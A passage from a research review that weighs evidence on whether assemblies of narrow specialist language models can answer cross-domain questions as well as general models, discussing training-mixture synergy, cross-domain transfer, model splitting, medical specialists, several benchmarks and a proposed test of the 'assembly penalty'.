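Here sₖₗ is roughly the logarithm of the number of tokens in the scarcer of domains k and l, and it is zero if either is absent. The coefficient σₖₗ measures how well the two domains work together and is the same for every benchmark. When it is positive, the pair acts like extra training text on benchmarks that the two domains help overall. If σ is 2.5, the two γ values add up to 0.01, and the scarcer domain has a billion tokens, the model behaves as if it had been trained on about 1.7 times as much text. With only a million tokens in the scarcer domain, the factor is still about 1.4. If the formula is right, a specialist model could get much of the benefit from a little text in a second field, but the researchers assumed this logarithmic form and did not test it separately.

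The largest estimates of σ were +2.55 for code with science and +2.40 for code with mathematics. Mathematics with books had the clearest negative value. Similarity of subject matter does not seem to explain the pattern, since web text and books showed no synergy even though they resemble each other more than code and science do.

The evidence for these pair effects is much weaker than for single domains. Adding all the pairs raised the median share of variation explained only from 90.6% to 91.2%. Eight domains form 28 pairs, but two underlying patterns account for 95% of the variation in the models' training mixtures. The shares of science, law and books tend to rise and fall together, so these models provide little evidence about combining science with law, the pair that matters for the solvent problem. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that their coefficients are associations and do not establish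 causation.

They also ran a controlled test, using the single-domain coefficients to predict a good and a bad training mixture for each of three benchmarks. They then trained small models on both mixtures and on an equal mixture. The table gives the results in bits per byte, where a lower score means the model assigned the correct answer a higher probability.

| Model size and benchmark | Equal mixture | Predicted good | Predicted bad |
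|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million, programming | 1.268 | 1.110 | 1.503 |
| 30 million, school maths | 1.818 | 1.779 | 1.935 |
| 30 million, following instructions | 1.451 | 1.513 | 1.551 |
| 150 million, programming | 0.868 | 0.721 | 1.058 |
| 150 million, school maths | 1.643 | 1.402 | 1.591 |
| 150 million, following instructions | 1.366 | 1.324 | 1.365 |

The good mixture beat the bad one in all six cases. But the equal mixture beat the good one once, and the bad mixture beat the equal one on school maths at the larger size. These results support the single-domain estimates, at least for very small models. The test did not use the pair coefficients, so the benefit that specialists cannot get separately remains untested.

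### Transfer depends on what the model already knows

Transfer also occurs after a model's initial training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem many times, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that a checker accepts. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used reinforcement learning on problems from mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and tables. They trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters either on 3,000 problems from a single domain or on all 18,000 together.

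The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training problems came from other domains. They improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless the training included those domains. Within mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores much more on the easier tests than on competition problems. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models' earlier training already included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so training on other domains helped bring out existing abilities.

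Another of their results fits this explanation. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with the trained model when both had 64 attempts at each problem. Training had made correct answers more frequent but had not clearly enabled the model to solve new problems. On logic puzzles, however, the trained models solved problems that the base models did not. Transfer that works by bringing out existing knowledge would not help a chemistry model with law if the model had never read any.

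Training on the full mixture matched or beat training on a single domain. The mixture included the same number of problems from the tested domain, but six times as many problems in total. This shows that the domains did not interfere much with each other, but not that training on many domains is better when the total amount of data is fixed.

Cheng and colleagues then trained the GURU models, in the same two sizes, on their full collection of about 92,000 problems from the six domains. They compared them with models that other developers had tuned mainly on mathematics. The table compares two 32-billion-parameter models built on the same base model.

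| Test | Maths-tuned model (ORZ) | Six-domain model (GURU) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME competition maths | 47.5 | 34.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 55.7 | 50.6 |
| Questions on financial reports (FinQA) | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 22.0 | 29.3 |
| Questions on tables (HiTab) | 63.3 | 82.0 |
| Zebra logic puzzles | 0.5 | 45.2 |

The maths-tuned model did better than GURU, the six-domain model, at both mathematics and science, so breadth did not help everywhere. The two were about equal on financial reports. The maths-tuned model almost always failed on logic puzzles, while GURU had been trained on similar puzzles. The two models were trained with different methods and amounts of data, so the gaps do not measure the effect of breadth alone.

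Training on harder problems in one field can also make a model worse in another. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model only on harder mathematics problems, its AIME score was 5.9 points higher than when they trained it on all the mathematics problems, but its HumanEval score fell from 82.3 to 73.1.

### Breadth as a substitute for missing data

If transfer mainly makes up for a shortage of data in the target field, its effect should shrink once that data is available. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OpenThoughts* by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions from a stronger model. They used one set of science problems and two sets of programming problems, one of which had raised science scores much more than the other. Each set had about 31,000 examples.

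| Training examples | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| Science | 48.8 |
| Code, stronger set | 47.3 |
| Code, weaker set | 36.7 |
| Science and stronger code set | 52.7 |
| Science and weaker code set | 52.7 |

The untuned model scored about 24, about what guessing among four options would give. Training on the stronger code set almost doubled that score without any science examples, probably because it taught the model to reason at length with its existing knowledge. But the 10.6-point difference between the code sets disappeared once the training also included science. The code training had made up for missing science data, and a science specialist trained on enough science data would not have benefited from the better code set.

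Both mixtures scored 3.9 points higher than science alone, but they contained twice as many examples, so the gain could come from the extra training rather than from code in particular. Mixing in science also lowered LiveCodeBench scores from about 45 to 20, although scores on two other programming tests hardly changed. A change in how the model presented its answers might explain this drop better than a loss of programming ability.

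These results favour specialists on single-domain questions, where developers can use more data to make up for the lack of transfer from other domains. They provide no evidence about questions that need science and code together.

### Specialists that share most of their training

A developer can also train one model on everything first and divide it into specialists later. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, sorted web text into 16 clusters by meaning, trained one model on all of them, made 16 copies, and trained each copy further on one cluster. A router sends each question to the copy whose cluster it most resembles. The total number of training tokens is

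total = shared tokens + 16 × tokens per specialist

so a shared token helps all 16 copies but counts only once.

They fitted a scaling law to find the best point to split. For models with 1.3 billion parameters and a total budget of 720 billion tokens, that point was after 340 billion shared tokens. This left about 24 billion tokens for each specialist, so about 93% of each specialist's training was general. The best shared fraction falls with larger budgets, but even if only a fifth of the total budget went to shared training, it would still make up 80% of each specialist's training.

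The split models scored 1.5% to 2% higher than a single model of the same size, on average over eight question-answering tests. They were also better at predicting text from five specialised sources. On legal text, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among) fell from 5.76 to 4.85, and on mathematics problems it fell from 8.14 to 7.81. Part of the advantage comes from storing more weights, because 16 models hold 16 times as many as one, even though only one model runs for each question.

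A small experiment by Seto and colleagues helps explain why it is useful to train one shared model before splitting it into specialists. They trained a tiny model to memorise two phone books, each with 80,000 invented entries. When the books were identical, shared training was always better. When they had no entries in common, one model could not hold both within a limited training budget, and using 20% to 40% of the budget for shared training before splitting worked best. Shared training avoids relearning common material for every field, and splitting gives each specialist more room for facts that other fields don't need.

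Training specialists separately from the start did much worse for the 1.3-billion-parameter language models. It worked better only for models about a tenth that size that had been trained on an unusually large amount of text for their size. These results are consistent with Barnett's argument that adapting one broad model is cheaper than building each specialist from scratch.

In a further test, Seto and colleagues let the router choose between only two of the 16 specialists. This lowered the average score by 3.1 points when the models had shared 10 billion of their 150 billion training tokens, and by 1.9 points when they had shared 120 billion. The results suggest that the specialists were broad enough to substitute for each other fairly well, and better after more shared training.

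Such models do best in one domain, but they are not specialists in the way AlphaFold is. The method also sends each question to a single model, so it doesn't test whether the 16 models could solve an integration task together. If one of them did solve such a task, the ability might well come from the shared training phase, when it read text from every cluster.

### Specialists and general models within one field

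*MedLLM* (2026) says the dominant way to build medical language models is to train existing models further on medical text. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues did this with 7.3 million German medical documents from the web in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026). They then merged each tuned model with the original to restore its ability to follow instructions. The table gives average accuracy on four German medical tests.

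| Model | Before medical training | After training and merging |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 49.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 59.1% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion parameters | 71.9% | 74.9% |

Medical training helped every model, but the better small specialist still scored 6.7 points below the larger general model, which had no such training. The gap was small in anatomy (65.2% against 66.7%) and much wider on medical exam questions translated from English (54.2% against 68.8%). The larger model may have been better at reasoning about unfamiliar cases, or it may have learned more medical facts. Because the models differ in size as well as training, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from breadth and how much from scale.

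The same group followed the training process more closely in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), using eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini compared their answers to medical questions with those of the next larger general model. The preference score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model against the 14-billion-parameter general model rose from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 means the two are equal. The 3-billion-parameter version improved only from 0.07 to 0.16 against the 7-billion-parameter general model.

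The models began to sound like medical experts before they had learned most of the medicine. Preference scores typically reached 90% of their eventual gain after 1.7 billion training tokens, and multiple-choice accuracy did so after 3.5 billion. The difference was uncertain because only six models allowed a direct comparison. If it holds more widely, a router or reader that judges the specialists in an assembly by how their answers sound could trust an undertrained one too much.

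Doll and colleagues tested the medical models on general subjects and found no catastrophic forgetting. The customer-support models, by contrast, lost much of their ability on each other's tasks. How narrow a tuned model becomes depends on its training data and on whether its developer takes steps to preserve other skills, so a model labeled "medical" may still be broad.

### What single-domain tests leave out

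The programming, science and medical tests in these studies mostly measure one domain at a time. They can show that a specialist is worth consulting, or that a general model loses little accuracy by learning several fields. But a model could do well on separate tests of chemistry and law and still fail to account for how a plant's running hours affect which solvents it is allowed to use.

A direct test would train four models of the same size, like those in the constructed example, and measure their scores on integration tasks. Each model should get the same total amount of text, with neutral material filling any gap, so that the model trained on both fields does not score higher just because it had more training text. The shared starting model would also need to have had little training on chemistry or law, which rules out most existing models.

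A fifth model could learn from texts that already connect the two fields, such as environmental permits and the technical reports behind them. In Karmim and colleagues' study, small models learned to answer two-hop questions only from combined statements. If integration works the same way, training on separate chemistry and law documents may not be enough, even for a general model. A chemistry specialist might then gain more from a modest collection of environmental permits than from a much larger collection of unrelated legal texts.

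## Measured results on questions that span several domains

Several benchmarks compare how well single models answer questions from one field with how well they answer questions that mix fields. These benchmarks can show whether mixed questions are harder, but only tests of combined models directly measure how well assemblies perform, and few such tests exist.

### How much harder mixed questions are for single models

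*XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on conversations that each draw on one to four domains. The benchmark has 8,598 of these conversations, called sessions, covering 20 domains. A session has about six questions on one topic, and later questions build on earlier ones. The table gives results for problems with a definite answer.

| Domains in the session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
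|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions passed, average of six large models | 38.7% | 28.1% | 26.7% | 27.1% |
| Sessions passed, GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 28.8% | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| Sessions passed, Mixtral-8x7B | 74.6% | 46.4% | 48.5% | 49.4% |
| Word recall, average of six large models | 28.8% | 25.8% | 22.5% | 18.2% |

Word recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. A model passes a session if its recall averages at least 50%.

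The pass rate that Gong and colleagues report falls by 11.6 points as they add domains, but 10.6 of those points are lost with the second domain and the rate hardly changes afterwards. Recall falls fairly steadily, as does the share of answers that a panel of language models judged correct, which drops from 37.1% with one domain to 26.8% with four. These results do not fit the paper's description of a collapse that speeds up as domains are added.

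The scoring is doubtful. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, passed far more sessions than GPT-5.2. Recall ignores extra words, so a model can gain by writing a long answer when the instructions ask for a short one. F1 penalizes extra words, and the two models have similar F1 scores on single-domain problems, 22.4 and 22.0. Mixtral still led on mixed problems, so answer length cannot fully explain its advantage.

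Average accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 31.8% with one domain to 15.2% with four, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Lack of knowledge alone would not push models so far below chance, but wrong answer keys or a scorer that misread the replies could. The paper's appendix also gives two sets of average pass rates that disagree. One falls from 40.2% with one domain to 29.3% with four, and the other falls from 14.3% to 7.2%.

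Reasoning problems make up about 8% of the questions in single-domain sessions and 72% in four-domain sessions. Gong and colleagues adjusted for this difference, and among reasoning problems alone, recall fell only from 37.5% to 32.9%. They instructed models to give the final answer without written reasoning, which may account for some of the difficulty.

The fairest comparison uses only the opening question of each mixed session. A language model composed that question from single-domain questions, one per domain, so the researchers could compare recall on it with average recall on those questions. Recall fell from 19.6% to 16.3% for two domains, from 19.2% to 13.3% for three, and from 19.9% to 14.7% for four. Mixing fields therefore seems to lower recall, but recall rose from 34.1% to 48.6% for biology with medicine, and it also rose for five of the other 23 pairs. Even this comparison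 cannot isolate the effect of combining fields, because each composed question has new wording and a new answer.

The benchmark estimates how much each field contributes to a question, but it does not check whether the answer in one field changes the answer in another. Many of its questions could therefore be split into parts that can be answered independently. It also combines fields with similar questions, such as biology and chemistry, and no mixed session includes law.

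Two other benchmarks support the finding that questions spanning several domains are harder. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which covers biology, chemistry and materials science, 28 models averaged 38.6% on 602 questions within one discipline and 32.0% on 514 questions that crossed disciplines. The researchers also labelled each question with narrower subfields, and accuracy was about the same for questions with one label (39.5%) and two (39.3%) but fell to 32.7% for three and 30.5% for four. *NatureBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can match the published results of papers in Nature journals. Nine of its ten agents fell further short on the 15 tasks that crossed disciplines than on the 75 that did not.

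Questions that cross fields may be harder for other reasons, such as longer descriptions or less familiar methods. None of the three benchmarks compared a general model with an assembly, so their results are not evidence that an assembly's scores would drop more than a general model's.

### Subject specialists in a fixed order

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *S-DAG*, came closest to testing an assembly of specialists. The name stands for subject-based directed acyclic graph, a diagram of subjects joined by arrows that never form a loop. The system answers a question in four steps:

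1. A small neural network predicts which subjects the question needs, usually no more than five, and which of them support which others.
2. For each subject, the system chooses the model that did best in that subject on 200 profiling questions.
3. The models for the supporting subjects answer first. Each model receives the original question and the text of any models whose arrows lead to it.
4. The model for the main subject reads their contributions and gives the final answer.

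The system could choose from 14 specialists, with 7 to 13 billion parameters each. Dong and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions from three existing exams, using only questions that a language model had labelled with several subjects. The table gives average accuracy across the three exams.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Specialists assigned to subjects at random | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model | 52.8% |
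| Router that sends each question to one model in the pool | 56.0% |
| Debate between copies of Qwen2.5-7B | 56.4% |
| S-DAG | 59.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, a large general model | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, a large general model | 60.1% |

In S-DAG, the lead specialist, rather than a separate general model, was instructed to synthesise what the other experts had written. An assembly of small specialists thus nearly matched general models five to ten times the size of any one specialist, the best existing evidence in favour of assemblies. The size comparison is less impressive for the whole system, since the 14 specialists together hold about 115 billion parameters, although the system made only about four model calls per question.

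All 14 specialists listed in the extended version of the paper, *S-DAG* (2025), are tuned versions of general models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen, so they are not narrow in the way AlphaFold is. They still seem to have had real gaps, because assigning them at random gave a lower score than one small general model working alone. But some were built on Llama 2, which is older and weaker than Qwen2.5, so part of that low score may be due to poor models rather than narrow ones.

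Consulting several models beat sending the question to one by 3.7 points. Some of this gain may come from the extra calls, since debate between copies of Qwen2.5-7B gained 3.6 points over a single copy without adding expertise. Dong and colleagues describe the profiling questions in one passage as a random selection from the test set and in another as a separate set. If they came from the test set, the comparison favoured S-DAG.

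More seriously, few of the questions may be integration tasks. To find multi-subject questions, the researchers asked a language model three times to name the two to five subjects each question needs, and kept the subjects it named every time. A model that must name at least two subjects will do so even when one is enough. In the paper's own illustration, a question gives the diameter of a pupil as 5 mm and the aperture of a telescope as 50 cm, and asks how much more light the telescope gathers. The telescope is 100 times as wide, so it gathers 10,000 times as much light. This calculation requires no biology, yet the question is labeled 40% mathematics, 35% physics, 20% biology and 5% engineering.

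S-DAG also cannot represent mutual dependence. Its training labels draw an arrow from each low-weight subject to each high-weight one, and information flows only along the arrows. In the solvent problem, a law model in the lead could receive the chemistry model's temperature but could not send back a request for a lower one. Letting all the chosen models exchange text in both directions lowered accuracy to 57.3% and doubled the number of calls. Questions like the telescope one did not require the models to adjust their answers to one another, so this result is weak evidence about two-way exchange on harder problems.

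### Searching over a general model and a specialist

*MMA* (Mixture of Multi-Domain Agents; Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) paired one general model with one specialist and searched for the best way to combine them on each question. The search builds a tree of possible steps, in which either model can answer, the specialist can write out relevant knowledge and revise it, or the system can restate the question more clearly. The general model can then answer using the specialist's notes.

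The system scores a path through the tree without access to the right answer. It takes the first part of one model's answer, has the other model complete it, and gives a higher score if the two endings agree. After 15 rounds of search, it follows the steps with the highest scores to a final answer.

The general model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the specialists were a Chinese legal model and a Chinese financial model. Each average in the table also includes a test of general ability.

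| System | Legal tests | Financial tests |
|---|---|---|
| General model, one answer | 34.8% | 51.3% |
| Specialist, one answer | 42.6% | 56.0% |
| Specialist, majority vote of 32 answers | 47.6% | 59.1% |
| MMA | 53.7% | 62.7% |

MMA beat even the majority vote, though it used more computation. The researchers estimate that it takes about 75 model runs per question. Mixing the two models' answers without the search did worse than the specialist's majority vote on both sets of tests, so the search accounts for at least part of MMA's gain.

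Either model could do the integration. On one legal task, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.9% without the general model's answers and to 63.4% without the specialist's. But the general model still checked the specialist's work when its own answers were removed, so every version of MMA included a general model.

"Cross-domain" here means combining legal or financial knowledge with general reasoning. The legal task asks for the total value of the goods in a criminal case. In one example, a man steals two watches and some cash from two homes and a car. The items add up to 46,100 yuan, but the general model misread one amount and answered 48,000, and the legal model answered 24,968. Solving this takes some legal sense of what counts before adding the amounts, and the addition doesn't affect that judgment.

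A stronger general model made the specialist much less necessary. DeepSeek alone scored 93.4% on the task, compared with 70.6% for Llama and the legal model together. Adding a legal specialist raised DeepSeek's score to 96.2% but lowered its score on the general test from 84.5% to 83.8%, which Jia and colleagues attribute to useless knowledge from the specialist. The results support using a capable general model and adding a specialist when a question requires one.

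### Simulated scientists on Humanity's Last Exam

*MirrorMind* (2025) describes a system that imitates a committee of scientists. One test used 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines. The researchers chose text-only questions whose keywords pointed to two or more fields.

For each question, the system identifies the fields involved, looks up relevant concepts in a database of research, and finds up to 24 scientists who work on them. It creates an agent for each scientist by giving GPT-4o mini that person's most relevant papers. Each agent writes a plan, and the system merges the plans into one. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, a general research model with 30 billion parameters, then reads the merged plan and answers the question.

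With the plan, the research model answered six questions correctly (12%), up from three (6%) without it. Even in the best case, with three questions gained and none lost, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result a quarter of the time. The baseline also had no plan, so a plan from a single copy of GPT-4o mini might have helped as much as one from a committee.

MirrorMind used general models for every step, including integration. Its "scientists" were copies of one model given different material to read, so MirrorMind is more a test of retrieval and planning than of specialist models.

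### A decisive test

A good test has to separate the difficulty that mixed questions pose for every model from the loss caused by dividing knowledge between models. Comparing an assembly's scores on single-domain and mixed questions cannot do this, because a general model's score falls too. The useful quantity is how much further the assembly falls:

assembly penalty = (A_separable − A_mutual) − (G_separable − G_mutual)

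Suppose the general model scores 80% on separable questions and 60% on questions with mutual dependence, while the assembly scores 78% and 40%. The general model loses 20 points and the assembly loses 38, so the penalty, which is the assembly's additional loss, is 18 points.

The questions would come in pairs that use the same facts, one separable and one with mutual dependence, like the two versions of the solvent problem. A plant simulator could find the right answer by trying every option. It could also verify the dependence by fixing the legal choice at each possible value and checking whether the best temperature changes, then fixing the temperature and checking whether the best legal choice changes. The researchers would discard any question where the dependence runs only one way, and any that one specialist can solve alone.

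The test needs specialists trained for the purpose, with exams to confirm that each one can answer questions in its own field but not in the other. Existing specialists would not be enough, because a model labeled a specialist may have no advantage in its domain. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models for science, notes that these models are often limited to one domain, such as predicting drug approval or interpreting genomes. But when *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) compared a general model with science specialists built on the same Llama base, the general model typically did better in every domain.

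Comparing two specialists with one general model is awkward because the specialists together have twice as many weights as a general model the size of either one. The simplest solution is to train two general models on the combined chemistry and law texts, one the size of a single specialist and one twice that size. Every system should then get the same amount of computation per question, counting both input and output.

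The final answer has to come from a specialist or from a fixed program that compares the specialists' ratings of each option, because a general reader could combine the knowledge itself. A specialist that gives the answer still has to understand ordinary sentences. The researchers could check this by putting all the relevant facts from both fields in its prompt. If it still fails, it has a problem with reading or reasoning, and its failures in the main test are weak evidence about the effects of dividing knowledge between specialists.

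Several versions of the system would help locate any loss.

| Version | How the models combine | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Text | They exchange messages over several rounds | Whether specialists can ask for what they lack |
| Shared context | They take turns writing one text that both can read in full | The loss from choosing what to put in a message |
| Merged weights | Both sets of weight changes act in every forward pass | Whether joining internals avoids the limits of text |
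| Two copies of the general model | They exchange messages under the same rules | The cost of exchanging text when both models know both fields |
| Specialists with a general reader | A general model reads their messages and answers | How much the reader contributes |

If the specialists fail but two copies of the general model succeed under the same rules, the cause is the specialists' narrowness, not the exchange of text. If the specialists fail with messages but succeed in a shared context, they have the right knowledge but send poorly chosen messages. The merged version should run once without joint training examples and once with a few, because such examples made a large difference to Chen and colleagues' adapters.

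The test would have to be much larger than MirrorMind's. If accuracies are near 50% and the four scores are treated as independent, estimating the penalty to within five percentage points takes about 1,500 questions of each kind. The result would hold only for the fields tested, so the test should include both a pair of neighbouring fields, such as chemistry and biology, and a distant pair.

Researchers could then repeat the experiment with specialists that share increasing amounts of general training before they specialise. The most useful result for a rule that makes narrow models open and keeps general ones closed would be how broad the specialists can become before the penalty disappears.
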